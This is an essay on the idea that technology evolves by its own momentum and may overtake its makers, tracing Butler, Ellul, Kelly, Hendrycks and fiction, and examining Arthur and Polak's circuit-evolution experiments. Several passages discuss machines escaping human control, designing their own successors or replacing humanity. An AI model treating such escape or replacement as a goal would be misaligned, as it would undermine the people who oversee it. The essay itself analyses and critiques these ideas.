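# Technological progress as a self-driving process that may overtake and replace its makers

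## What does it mean for technology to have its own momentum?

Since the 1860s, writers have argued that technology develops without anyone planning the whole process, and that it is leading from simple tools to machines that will surpass people and perhaps replace them. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, the English writer Samuel Butler traced machinery from the lever to the great steamships of his day and concluded that people were creating their own successors. Others have since taken up parts of the idea, including a French sociologist, an American magazine editor and, most recently, researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). They disagree about a great deal, including whether to welcome or fear such an outcome.

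In ordinary speech, the "momentum" of technology covers three ideas that philosophers and historians have separate names for, and it helps to consider each one before asking whether it is true. Technological determinism is the thesis that technology develops by its own logic and that this development shapes society; most historians of technology reject it. Autonomous technology is the thesis that technical development follows its own requirements and escapes human choice. The historian Thomas Hughes used "technological momentum" for a more modest claim, that large technical systems are easy to shape when new and hard to redirect once established.

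### Tools and technology

The claim that technology has its own momentum is about technology in the collective sense, the whole stock of devices, methods and technical knowledge available to a society. It is not about single tools such as a hammer, which stays where the carpenter leaves it. One person's choices have much less effect on the whole stock than on a single tool. A carpenter can refuse to own a nail gun, but the building trade will still expect her to put up walls at nail-gun speed.

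In *What Technology Wants*, Kevin Kelly (2010), the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, treats technology as a whole as something like an evolving organism, which he calls the technium. In a Carnegie Council talk, also titled *What Technology Wants*, he defines it to include the culture of tools and "the self-reinforcing system of creating them". The French sociologist Jacques Ellul took on a broader subject in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954. He wrote about "technique", which he defined as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of life. Technique includes office routines and propaganda, and machines are only a small part of it.

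On the usual account, technology can follow a course that nobody set because it grows by an emergent process, in which many local decisions produce an orderly pattern that nobody intended. Language is a familiar example. Over a few centuries of the Middle Ages, English lost most of the endings that had shown which noun was the subject and which the object, and word order came to show this instead. People wanted their neighbours to understand them, children copied what they heard, and small changes built up into rules that grammarians can write down, though nobody planned them.

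People may still design each step. In *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, an essay on his website The Technium, Kelly grants that technical evolution, unlike biological evolution, has people as its designers. But nobody designs the combined result of the steps. Kelly borrows an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner, in which reindeer herders in the Sevettijärvi region of Lapland deliberately replaced their dogsleds and skis with snowmobiles. They neither chose nor intended the resulting upheaval in the ecological and social relationships on which their culture depended.

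### Natural selection without biology

Many arguments about the future of machines lean on the theory of evolution, so its logic needs stating exactly. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, and Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. The conditions are:

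- **Variation.** The members of a population differ from one another.
- **Inheritance.** Parents that contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring that do so too.
- **Differences in reproduction.** In a given environment, some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others.

As long as all three conditions hold, the population will change. Genes are not required, and Lewontin pointed out that cultural inheritance would work as well. Scarcity is not required either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster will still make up a growing share of the total.

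Lewontin's clearest example involves molecules rather than organisms. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA, a molecule that can carry genetic information, with an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutants. When the mixture also contained a chemical that hinders copying, ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Over 41 minutes, the ordinary RNA would double ten times and grow about a thousandfold, while the mutant would double just over twenty times and grow about 1.5 millionfold. A mutant that began as one molecule in a thousand would by then be in the majority, provided the ingredients lasted. Without the chemical, both kinds doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

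In this theory, fitness is therefore the rate at which a trait spreads in a particular environment. It doesn't measure how good the trait is, and a trait can spread while harming the population that carries it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the example of male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by other males so that the mother will mate again sooner. By one estimate, this accounts for a quarter of cub deaths. A gene for kindness to all cubs would lose out, even if lions in general would be much better off with it.

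Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, applies the same three conditions to technology. He replaces inheritance with retention, which requires only that each new version resemble the one before. Web browsers meet the conditions because they differ in their features, new releases keep much of the old code, and users download some far more than others. Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022, and its replacement, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

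The parallel is fair, but Lewontin's condition is stricter than retention, because he required *success* to pass from parent to offspring. A browser may closely resemble its predecessor and still fail if the features that won users last year put them off this year, and then selection has nothing to accumulate. Lewontin was also wary of his own generalisation. He wrote that selection on units other than the individual organism had an excess of theory and almost no direct verification. Whether a class of machines meets the three conditions has to be checked in each case.

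### Six claims

The view that technology is driving itself past its makers contains at least six claims:

1. Technology builds on itself. Existing devices and methods supply the parts for new ones, and often the problems that call for them.
2. It moves in a direction, from simple tools toward more capable ones.
3. It speeds up.
4. It carries machines past human ability.
5. People cannot steer or stop it.
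6. The machines replace their makers.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the rest, though people who hold the whole view tend to treat it that way. A process can build on itself quickly and still level off well below human ability. A government could build a machine that surpasses people as a single project, planned from start to finish, which would make the fourth claim true even if the first three were false. Machines could also replace people without surpassing them, since an employer may prefer a machine that does the job somewhat worse at a tenth of the price. And people might deliberately hand over their affairs to machines, in which case they would be replaced without having first lost control.

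A review of Kelly's book in American Scientist likewise split its outlook into separate propositions: that technology forms a coherent whole, that it has its own trajectory, that its forms come in an inevitable sequence, that it grows toward complexity, and that people benefit as it accelerates. The reviewer was not convinced of any of them, but each needs its own refutation.

Someone who gives each of the six claims an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give all six together only about 26%. The claims are surely not independent (machines that surpass people would be harder to steer, for example), so the combined figure should be higher. But it would still have to be lower than the confidence with which people often assert all six.

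The table shows where five writers stand. Ray Kurzweil, the only one not yet introduced, is an American inventor known for his "law of accelerating returns", the idea that progress in computing and other fields compounds. "In part" means that the writer accepts one half of a claim and rejects or qualifies the other.

| | Builds on itself | Has a direction | Speeds up | Passes human ability | Escapes control | Replaces its makers |
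|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | in part | accepts | leaves open | accepts | leaves open | in part |
| Ellul | accepts | in part | accepts | leaves open | accepts | denies |
| Kelly | accepts | accepts | accepts | in part | in part | denies |
| Kurzweil | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | in part | denies |
| Hendrycks | accepts | in part | accepts | accepts | denies | in part |

Several cells in the table need explanation. On the first claim, Butler saw that machines already helped to make machines, but he thought their kind could not continue without people. On direction, Ellul held that technical progress within a civilisation is irreversible but has no goal, while for Hendrycks selection leads toward whatever spreads best, even if no one would call it better. On speed, Butler thought machines were progressing far faster than animals and plants, but he did not claim that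 their progress was accelerating.

The writers' subjects differ most in the fourth column. Ellul was writing about methods and organisations, not about a machine that outthinks people. Kelly lists sentience among the qualities that technology gains over time, but he has argued elsewhere against the idea of a machine smarter than people in every respect.

These writers also disagree about whether people can control technology. Butler called for the destruction of every machine, and said that if this was impossible, servitude had already begun. Ellul called it vanity to pretend that anyone could check or guide the technical world then taking shape. Yet in his foreword to the 1964 American edition he denied being a fatalist and named three things that could prove his forecast wrong: a general war, an act of God, or enough people recognising the danger and resolving to change course. According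 to Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly's WHAT TECHNOLOGY WANTS* (2010), Kelly thinks that nobody can prevent technology's course in the long run, but he also wants individuals and communities to choose their tools with care. Kurzweil thinks a general halt is unworkable and favours defences against particular dangers. Hendrycks considers loss of control likely if competition runs unchecked, but he proposes countermeasures, which assume that some steering is possible.

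None of the five flatly predicts that machines will do away with people. Butler expected people to live under the machines as horses and dogs live under us, probably in comfort. Ellul wrote that human beings are always necessary, but that anyone with the training will do. Kelly expects the range of human choice to keep growing. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, and Hendrycks treats displacement as a danger to avert. Others defend the full claim, but fewer than the popular version of the idea suggests.

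### Unplanned, inevitable, uncontrollable

Much of the confusion in this subject comes from treating "unplanned", "inevitable" and "uncontrollable" as synonyms. A development is unplanned if nobody intended the overall result. It is inevitable if it would have happened under any plausible course of history. It is uncontrollable if people who see it coming and want to change it cannot.

One of Ellul's examples shows that a technology's effects can be unplanned without being inevitable or uncontrollable. To make housework easier, people installed kitchen units that sent their garbage down the sink, and the rivers became badly polluted. Nobody planned the pollution, but households had managed with dustbins before, and a town could forbid the units or clean the water. Ellul took this as an example of technique engendering itself, because cleaning a river means finding a way to put oxygen back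 into it, so one technique had created the need for another. He was right that one problem led to the next, but the example does not show that anyone was bound to follow that chain, since a ban on the units would have stopped it at the start.

The Technium essay also distinguishes two senses of "inevitable." In the weak sense, almost every possible invention is inevitable, because someone will build it sooner or later. In the strong sense, an invention has to come into wide use, whatever people might prefer. Kelly's test case is the picture phone. An artist sketched one in 1878, two years after Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone, and the German post office showed working prototypes in 1938. AT&T put commercial versions in New York phone booths after the 1964 World's Fair, but dropped the product about ten years later, never having had more than about 500 subscribers. Some 45 years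 after the fair, Kelly was talking to his daughter in Shanghai over a free video link, but he wrote that video calling was still not common. It has since become common. The picture phone would have seemed to disprove inevitability in 1975 and would seem to prove it today, which is a reason to be cautious about judging inevitability from the record at any single date.

A development can also be inevitable in outline and open in detail. Kelly thinks that electrification had to come in some form, but that this didn't settle the choice between alternating and direct current, or between profit-making and nonprofit business models. He says in Smithsonian Magazine's *Wired Founder Kevin Kelly On the Technologies That Will Dominate Our Future* that by calling a technology inevitable, he means a general drift in its large forms. He counts telephones as inevitable, but not the iPhone. But this distinction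 depends on how broadly one describes the technology. "Some means of talking at a distance" looks inevitable, and so would nearly anything described that generally.

British railway builders took over a track width of 4 feet 8½ inches from horse-drawn tramways, and workers from Britain carried it to America along with their tools. Another width would have worked. But once thousands of miles of track and rolling stock used that one, changing it became very expensive, so later engineers had almost no freedom to choose a different width.

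Whether technology can be controlled also depends on whether people act alone or together. Ellul thinks an individual has no visible influence on the course of technique, but a large enough number of individuals might overturn it. Hendrycks makes a similar distinction about AI. A company or country that holds back will lose ground to rivals that do not, but global coordination on an unprecedented scale could end the competition that drives the selection.

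## Who first argued that machines would overtake us?

Samuel Butler seems to have been the first to argue at length that machines would overtake us, though others had come close. In *Coningsby*, an 1844 novel by the future prime minister Benjamin Disraeli, the narrator marvels at machines making machines in industrial Manchester. In 1860, within a year of the publication of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin's American friend Asa Gray compared the theory to boatbuilding. People alter boats, keep the best sorts and let the others wear out. If boats could breed, Gray wrote, they would pass on the alterations as cattle do. Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin, in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of their history of self-reproducing machines, think this may be the first published analogy between biological evolution and technology. But they say in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018)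 that they searched mainly in English, so an earlier case may exist in another language.

Butler decided against becoming a clergyman, sailed from England in 1859 and set up a sheep run about 90 miles from Christchurch, New Zealand, where he got hold of Darwin's book. In December 1862 he explained natural selection to readers of the Christchurch *Press* in a dialogue, later collected in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). His example was the settlers' cats. They multiplied while there were plenty of quail to eat, but once prey ran short, famine would kill the weaker and less cunning cats and leave the rest to breed. Darwin came across a copy and sent it to a magazine editor, praising it for "so clear and accurate a view" of his theory. So Butler already understood the theory well when he applied it to machines six months later.

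### The letter of 1863

Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines* in the *Press* on 13 June 1863 under the name "Cellarius". He describes the lever, wedge, inclined plane, screw and pulley as the earliest forms of "mechanical life", and suspects that they all descend from the lever. His most advanced example is the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship afloat. Plants and animals had hardly changed in the time machines took to develop that far. He concludes that a new kingdom of nature has appeared. Vegetable life developed from the mineral world, animal life followed vegetable life, and mechanical life is now following both, though it is still in its prehistoric stage.

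Butler argues that people select machines for their usefulness, much as natural selection acts on living things. He compares the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe to a vestigial organ. It was once a broad, flat foot that kept the hot pipe from marking the table, and it shrank as it fell out of use. He thinks such leftovers are rarer in machines than in animals because people select faster than nature does. Machines can also become smaller as they progress. Watches descend from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and Butler thinks they might one day drive clocks to extinction.

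People are daily giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", and Butler's forecast depends on his claim that this power will be to machines what intellect has been to the human race. He predicts that machines will then surpass us in both strength and self-control, since they will have no jealousy, greed or guilty conscience to disturb them.

Butler argues that machines at this stage will still need people to feed them, repair them and build their young, so they will treat us about as kindly as we treat our horses. He compares this with our need for animals. If every animal in Great Britain except man died and all foreign trade stopped, the loss of human life would be terrible, and machines without people would be at least as badly off.

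Butler suggests that machines may eventually develop reproductive organs of their own, since machinery already helps to make machinery and people want it to do more. This is inconsistent with his claim a few lines earlier that bringing young machines into the world will always remain in human hands. It also weakens his comfortable picture of humans domesticated by machines, because the only reason he gives for machines to treat us well is that they need us, and they would lose that reason if they could reproduce without our help.

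Butler's remedy is "war to the death" against every machine and a return to humanity's primeval condition. If that is impossible, he says, we are already slaves. It's hard to tell how seriously he meant any of this, and scholars still disagree about whether he was supporting or criticising Darwin. The novelist E. M. Forster, who learned from Butler, called him "a master of the oblique" who muddled the actual and the impossible until readers couldn't tell them apart.

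### What Butler saw and what he inferred

Much of the letter relies on facts anyone could check in 1863. Machines had become far more complex within a few centuries. Steam engines regulated their own speed, factories used machines to make parts for other machines, and more people tended machines every year.

Butler was also right that machines were changing faster than animals, but this supports his conclusion less than he wanted, because the speed of a change doesn't show how far it will go. For example, a child grows faster than an oak but stops at about eighteen.

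Butler had no evidence that self-regulation could lead to intellect. The governor on a steam engine is a pair of spinning weights that closes the steam valve when the engine runs too fast, and it keeps only the engine's speed steady. No machine of 1863 could learn or cope with a situation its maker hadn't foreseen, and Butler doesn't explain why adding more governors would produce one that could. The nearest thing to evidence was Charles Babbage's work on calculating machines, which Butler's letter doesn't mention.

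The claim that machines reproduce had a little more support, because machine tools did cut parts for other machine tools. But people designed the parts, assembled them and decided how many to make.

Another problem with the analogy is that if people choose machines for their usefulness, selection should produce better servants. Farmers have bred sheep for thousands of years, for example, without sheep becoming their masters. Butler did not answer this objection in the letter, but he found an answer within a decade.

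### Machines as limbs

In July 1865 Butler told readers of the *Press* that his earlier letter had been wrong to treat machines as creatures and expect them to triumph over mankind. He wrote the new piece, *Lucubratio Ebria* (roughly, "drunken night thoughts"), after returning to England, and blamed it on a late glass of whisky and water. He now argued that a machine is an extra limb. In his account, our ape ancestors carried sticks for so long that they came to walk upright, and then found that a stick could also serve as a weapon and a lever. Their minds grew because they had hands to examine things with. Bees have "a high civilisation", he wrote, but they hardly change from one century to the next because they never learned to give themselves extra limbs. People have kept adding them, from the umbrella to the railway train, "that seven-leagued foot which five hundred may own at once".

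On this view, machines can't overtake people, because a person and his tools form one organism and natural selection acts on the combination. Some people fall behind others because they have fewer tools, which Butler counts as limbs. He says that rich and poor now differ more in physical organisation than the so-called races do, since only the rich can take a steamer to England. He calls the Rothschild banking family the most astonishing organisms the world has ever seen.

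The two pictures differ over who is in charge. A person directs his own limbs, but a passenger can only choose which train to take. No passenger decides whether his country will have railways, and the image of the limb leaves out that larger choice.

Butler did not simply drop one view for the other. On 1 July 1865, the London journal *The Reasoner* published his enlarged version of the takeover argument. *Lucubratio Ebria*, his piece about machines as limbs, appeared four weeks later, though according to *Babbage Meets Darwin* he had written it first. In a later preface to *Erewhon*, Butler says the limb view led him to the theory in his book *Life and Habit* (1877), so he evidently went on taking it seriously.

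### The Book of the Machines

*Erewhon* (1872) is Samuel Butler's satirical novel about a traveller in a country that has destroyed its machines. Three chapters give the traveller's translation of the treatise that persuaded its people to do so. A character wrote the treatise, so some of it may not be Butler's own opinion, but it contains his best arguments.

The first chapter, *The Book of the Machines*, takes up consciousness. It argues that anyone who saw the earth when it was a hot ball of rock would have said, wrongly, that consciousness could never arise there. If a plant that closes on flies but ignores raindrops has some consciousness, a steam engine may have a little too. If the plant has none, then people descend from things without consciousness, and conscious machines could descend from existing machines in the same way. This is a good reason not to rule out machine consciousness,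 but it's no reason to expect it. The author fears none of the existing machines, only the speed at which they are turning into something else. He supposes that conscious beings have had some twenty million years to develop, while machines have made their great advances in the last thousand.

The second chapter, *The Machines*, answers opponents who say that machines must always remain inferior because people breed them as servants, and any machine that fails to serve is doomed. The author replies that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master", and that people stripped of every tool and the knowledge to make more would be extinct in six weeks. Machines can't fight one another as animals do, but people do the fighting for them. Anyone who doesn't encourage the best machines and discard the bad ones will fall behind competitors, and may die.

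This is a much better argument than the one in the 1863 letter. Each mill owner buys the loom that serves him best, and the looms need no desires of their own. But once his rivals have bought better looms, he has to buy them too, even if he dislikes what the mills are doing to the town. Selecting machines for their usefulness to each buyer can therefore lead to a result that no buyer would have chosen. Hendrycks's argument about competing AI developers has the same form.

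The treatise's author also says that machines have preyed upon "man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests". Taylor and Dorin take this to mean that machines live as parasites on their designers. The author also suggests the reverse, wondering whether man might become "an affectionate machine-tickling aphid". In the third chapter, also called *The Machines*, the author attributes the letter's comfortable picture of domestication to people he opposes. They expect no battle, because most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing at a lower price, and the change will be too gradual to shock them. The author says he has nothing in common with anyone who argues this way. The idea that machines could ever supersede his race horrifies him, and he expects so many others to feel the same that the country will stop mechanical progress.

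Butler also returns to reproduction, which the letter had left to the distant future. In *The Machines*, critics make several objections, and the author answers each with an example from nature:

- **Machines need people in order to reproduce.** Red clover needs the bumblebee, and nobody says that clover has no reproductive system.
- **The machine that makes a thimble isn't a thimble.** A butterfly doesn't produce a butterfly either. It lays an egg, which becomes a caterpillar and then a chrysalis.
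- **Most machines make no machines at all.** Most ants and bees don't breed, but leave it to a few members of the colony.
- **No steam engine was ever made entirely by other steam engines.** A complicated machine is really "a city or society", and each of its parts has its own special breeders.

The last answer is the most original. It replaces a machine that copies itself with an industry that reproduces as a whole, as factories of the 1870s already partly did. But the comparison with clover leaves out the important fact that an engineer, unlike a bee, decides what the next engine will be like and can refuse to build it.

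After years of arguing over whether to save a kind of mangle popular with washerwomen, the Erewhonians destroy every invention of the previous 271 years, and civil wars nearly ruin the country. The treatise *The Machines* had warned that a sudden loss of steam power would be like doubling the population without any more food. So the people of the novel can still stop their machines, but they suffer terribly for it. This is a more careful position than the letter's claim that anyone who can't destroy them all is already a slave.

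Only one writer in Erewhon seriously defends the machines, and he repeats Butler's 1865 argument that machines are extra human limbs. His one fear is that machines will make people's powers so equal, and competition so mild, that human bodies will degenerate until a person is "nothing but soul and mechanism". In the novel this worry belongs to the defender of machines, though Taylor and Dorin attribute it to Butler himself.

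### Selection without a breeder

Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later one of the founders of neoclassical economics, read a paper called *Ye Machine* to a discussion club in Cambridge. He wanted to know how much of the mind a mechanism could account for. *Babbage Meets Darwin* describes the machine he imagined, which has sensors, limbs and a brain made of wheels. When two wheels happen to turn together, the machine links them with a light band. Each repetition tightens the band until turning one wheel turns the other, so the machine learns to associate things that occur together. A second set of wheels lets it reason about sequences of future events.

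Marshall then supposed that the machine could make others like itself, with small accidental differences. Those best at getting fuel would run longest, and natural selection would be "in full operation". Butler had needed people to choose between machines, but Marshall's machines meet all three of Lewontin's conditions on their own. He also thought a very powerful machine might discover laws unknown to us and dig its own coal where nobody had heard of coal. But he simply assumed that a machine could copy itself, and he was trying to explain minds, not predict the future. The paper wasn't published until 1994, so it can't have had much influence on the writers who followed.

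George Eliot's 1879 version, a short chapter called *Shadows of the Coming Race*, was much easier to find. Her narrator imagines machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves. They put the least skilled out of work first and the most intellectual last, and human bodies become "pale, pulpy, and cretinous". Butler complained that she had "cribbed" *Erewhon*. Taylor and Dorin think she could have reached these ideas independently, because she read Darwin within days of publication and knew him personally.

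Eliot added the idea that the successors might feel nothing. The machines in Butler's letter enjoy "perpetual calm", but hers carry on discussions as intricate as ours with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence". If she is right, nobody would be left to benefit from whatever the machines achieved. Her narrator says, though, that nobody really holds such views.

### Decline through dependence

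In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagined a machine ruining people without surpassing them. Almost everyone lives alone in an underground cell, where a worldwide Machine meets every need. People have forgotten that humans built it, and they put its needs above their own. Anyone who refuses to worship it faces expulsion, called "Homelessness". People spend their time exchanging ideas while their bodies waste away. Then the "mending apparatus", which repairs the Machine, breaks down, and their civilisation collapses.

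Forster meant *The Machine Stops* as "a counterblast to one of the heavens of H. G. Wells". In the story, dependence is dangerous even if the Machine is no cleverer than the people inside it, because they can no longer live without it. His warning is more modest than Butler's and easier to believe, since it doesn't assume that self-regulating machines would develop intellect. But Forster has to assume that an entire population would let its skills lapse and keep none in reserve.

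### Merger and self-design

In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal extended the idea of machines as limbs. He expected people to replace more and more of their bodies with artificial parts, and called normal man "an evolutionary dead end". Taylor and Dorin describe his plan for hollow globes in space, about ten miles across, each home to twenty or thirty thousand people. The globes would repair themselves, build new globes and compete for sunlight and raw material, until the competition drove some of them out of the solar system. Selection would therefore act on settlements of people and machinery together. Bernal also thought humanity might split, with one branch merging with its machines and the other choosing a simpler life closer to nature.

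The idea of machines that design their own successors came from fiction, appearing in S. Fowler Wright's story *Automata*, also from 1929, and then in *The Last Evolution* (1932) by John W. Campbell, who became an influential science fiction editor. In Campbell's story, people and intelligent machines live together peacefully, and human creativity complements machine logic. When invaders arrive from another solar system, the machines design a cleverer machine to resist them, which leads to further rounds of design. The last of these machines defeats the invaders, but by then humanity is extinct. One of the last two people had consoled himself with the thought that machines improve overnight, while living things took thousands of years to advance a step.

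For Butler, machines improved only as fast as people could improve them, but in Campbell's story machines design their successors, so each new machine can speed up the work on the next. I. J. Good made this loop an explicit argument in 1965. People and machines in Campbell's story coexist sincerely, but machines still replace people after an alien invasion. Campbell was less hopeful in *The Machine* (1935), in which a race that has handed over all its work declines so badly that its machine leaves the planet to let them learn to look after themselves.

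Taylor and Dorin found that most of these writers thought machines would inevitably evolve to be ever more intelligent. They credit only the Czech playwright Karel Čapek with seriously considering human control over machine reproduction. In his play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", rebel robots besiege a factory whose staff hold the secret formula the robots need to make more of themselves. But Bernal deserves some credit too, because he expected people to keep artificial life as a helper and let it evolve freely only in experiments.

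In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), the mathematician Alan Turing cited *Erewhon* when he discussed how machines might take control. *Babbage Meets Darwin* groups him with John von Neumann, who in the same decade spoke of a coming "singularity" in the pace of technology. Working computers existed by then, and Turing had shown in 1936 that a single machine could carry out any calculation that someone could write down as exact instructions. That didn't prove that thinking is such a calculation, but it gave engineers a way to test the step for which Butler had no evidence.

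## How can technology build on itself?

Butler noticed that machines help to make other machines, but he said little about where a new kind of machine comes from. The economist W. Brian Arthur has worked out the fullest answer, which he calls combinatorial evolution in *Where Darwin doesn't fit* (2009). People make new technologies by combining existing ones, and each new technology can then become a part of others. A satellite navigation system, for example, combines satellites, atomic clocks, computer chips and radio equipment, all of which existed before it.

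The idea that technology builds on itself predates Arthur's work. In 1922, the sociologist William Ogburn pointed out that nobody could have invented the streetcar with the materials and skills of the last ice age. *Technology and Combinatorial Evolution* (Arthur, 2016) quotes this passage as a hint toward Arthur's own theory. Arthur added an explanation of how entirely new parts enter the stock available for later inventions, and he simulated the process on a computer.

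### From the triode to the radio

*The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) gives an example from early electronics. The triode is a vacuum tube in which a small voltage controls a larger current. In 1912 engineers combined it with other existing components to make an amplifier. The amplifier made possible the oscillator, which produces a pure, steady wave. Both helped make possible the heterodyne mixer, which shifts a signal from one frequency to another. Engineers could use these parts to build continuous-wave radio transmitters and receivers, and broadcasting followed, though the people who built the first amplifier didn't need to have it in mind.

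Combining existing parts can't explain all new technology. No arrangement of flint and obsidian will produce a medical scanner. Arthur (2009), in *Does Technology Evolve?*, therefore adds a second source of novelty, the capture of natural phenomena. Magnetic resonance imaging works because instruments can affect the spin of certain atomic nuclei, and radar works because metal objects reflect radio waves. Once engineers can use such an effect reliably, it becomes another part they can combine with others. But they need existing equipment to capture it, as radar required high-frequency transmitters and receivers.

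A growing stock of parts might lead to faster growth because the number of possible combinations rises faster than the number of parts. Ten parts can form 45 pairs, because each part can go with nine others and multiplying ten by nine counts every pair twice. Twenty parts can form 190. In general, *n* parts form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the parts roughly quadruples the pairs. The number of groups of three rises even faster, from 120 with ten parts to 1,140 with twenty. If people found a use for a fixed share of all combinations, invention would keep accelerating. *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (2014) discusses the implication that growth would reach infinity at a finite date.

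But these numbers count only the combinations people could try. Most are worthless, and finding the good ones takes time and money. The share of useful combinations may also shrink as the stock grows. The arithmetic shows that inventors are unlikely to run out of combinations, but not that they will keep finding good ones at any particular rate.

### An experiment with logic circuits

Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak tested whether combining technologies at random could produce anything complicated. The "technologies" in their experiment were logic circuits, which turn one pattern of 1s and 0s into another. They usually started with only one kind of circuit, the NAND gate, which has two inputs and outputs 0 only when both are 1. Enough NAND gates wired together can perform any logical operation, so random combination could in principle produce a circuit for any of them.

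They also gave the computer a list of 87 needs, counting each size of a function separately. Each need was a function, such as adding or comparing two numbers, with a table of the correct output for every possible input. At each step the program chose between 2 and 12 existing circuits, wired them together at random and checked the results against the list. It kept a new circuit that came closer to meeting some need than any earlier circuit, or that did the same job as an earlier one more efficiently. It could then use that circuit as a single part, like a chip.

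This rule gave credit for partial success. The program kept a circuit called TECH-712 that was supposed to add a pair of two-bit numbers (a bit is one binary digit). It got the two higher digits of the answer right and the lowest digit wrong. The program later built a correct adder by adding wiring to TECH-712 to fix the error.

After 250,000 steps, the basic version of the experiment had produced quite complicated circuits, though not all in the same run. One could add two four-bit numbers, another could tell whether two four-bit numbers were equal, and others could perform operations such as AND and OR on eight inputs at once. This took about 20 hours of computing, according to *An Experiment in Evolution*, an excerpt from Arthur's book *The Nature of Technology*.

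Progress came in bursts. In Arthur's example, the program might find a full adder, which adds two digits and a carry, only after 32,000 steps, but find adders for two-, three- and four-bit numbers soon afterwards. The order of discovery also affected what the program built next. In some runs it found a circuit for "implies" before the simpler one for "not", and it used "implies" heavily until simpler circuits replaced it, much as people would make more things out of bronze if they discovered it before iron.

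When the program found a better circuit, it also replaced the old one wherever it occurred. Parts that only the old circuit had used then dropped out, and sometimes their own parts did too. Arthur and Polak compare this to the end of horse transport, which made much carriage making and blacksmithing obsolete. Most of these waves of loss were small and a few were large, in roughly the proportions found in earthquakes and sandpile avalanches. They took this as a sign of "self-organised criticality", a state in which one small change can set off a collapse of almost any size. But the network was never big, so the pattern covers only a narrow range of sizes and the evidence for it is weak.

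### What happened when the needs changed

Arthur and Polak got their most informative results by changing the list of needs. They made a shorter list of 13 needs that would help with building adders, then removed one.

| Needs on the list | Result |
|---|---|
| The general list | Some runs took more than 675,000 steps to produce even a 4-bit adder |
| Only needs useful for building adders | An 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps |
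| The same short list without the full adder | Not even a 2-bit adder in a million steps |

The 8-bit adder has 16 inputs, which can form 65,536 patterns, and for each pattern its nine outputs can show any of 512 values. That allows more than 10^177,554 different tables of inputs and outputs, and only one of them is correct addition. Blind guessing would almost certainly not find it in 250,000 tries. The program found it by random wiring because it had already met simpler needs and could build on the results.

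Arthur's two popular accounts list the 8-bit adder among the results of the quarter-million-step experiment. According to the original paper, the basic version got only as far as a 4-bit adder, and the 8-bit adder came from the streamlined version. This matters because in the streamlined version the experimenters had picked out the needs that would lead to adders.

The last row of the table shows how much the result depended on those needs. The program had the same gates and wiring rules as before, and far more time, but nothing rewarded it for keeping the intermediate circuits that lead to a full adder. Arthur and Polak also replaced the intermediate needs with random tables of the same size, which worked less well. Their method depends on problems with a regular structure, where the solution to a small problem is a useful part of the solution to a larger one. Addition has this structure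 because a long sum is a series of short ones. Nobody knows how many engineering problems have it.

A similar experiment in biology suggests that one missing step doesn't always stop progress. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes small computer programs that copied themselves, mutated and competed for computing time. The programs earned extra time by performing logic functions. The hardest function, EQU, which tests whether two strings of digits match, evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When the researchers stopped rewarding one or two of the simpler functions, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations, so there were other routes to it. But they found that complex functions evolved by building on simpler ones only if selection favoured the simpler ones too.

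These results are good evidence that technology can build on itself, in the sense that simple parts can accumulate into complicated devices without anyone designing the whole. They are much weaker evidence that technology drives itself, because Arthur and Polak supplied the needs. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) makes the same observation and adds that such models leave out the exchange between science and technology. Arthur and Polak's circuits never captured a new phenomenon, so the experiment tested only combination.

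Arthur and Polak would have preferred to let simulated agents generate the needs, but they used a fixed list for simplicity. They note that real technologies create some needs themselves. Cars need filling stations, for example, and Ellul's polluted rivers needed oxygen. If every need arose this way, the process could run with very little outside direction. But a simulation with a fixed list can't test whether that happens, and in most cases somebody still has to decide that a need is worth paying to meet.

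Arthur says that technology "creates itself out of itself", but only with people's help, as a coral reef does with the help of small organisms. According to a more explicit note in the 2004 paper, technology creates itself if we "bracket the human activities" that create it. Setting those activities aside is reasonable for studying how parts accumulate, but it can't help decide whether people are in charge, because their role is what is in dispute. The coral comparison has the same weakness as Butler's comparison of engineers to bees, since polyps, unlike people, can't decide to build something else.

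### More inventors

In *Investigation Into Open-Ended Fitness Landscape Through Evolutionary Logical Circuits*, Suyama and Sato (2020) used a modified version of the same program to test whether combination speeds up in proportion to the number of inventors. They simulated groups of one, two, four and eight inventors. Each inventor worked alone during a trial, but everyone could use the results in the next one. They ran each group size 20 times, with up to 100,000 trials per run.

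A single inventor never met all the goals in the time allowed. Pairs did so in 2 runs out of 20, groups of four in 11 of the 19 runs that worked properly, and groups of eight every time, taking between 37,000 and 77,000 trials. Larger groups were clearly faster, but Suyama and Sato found that doubling the group less than doubled the speed at which inventions accumulated. Inventions came in a series of S-shaped curves, with a rapid rise after each key circuit, which no group could build on until one of its members had found it, and then a plateau as the circuit's uses ran out.

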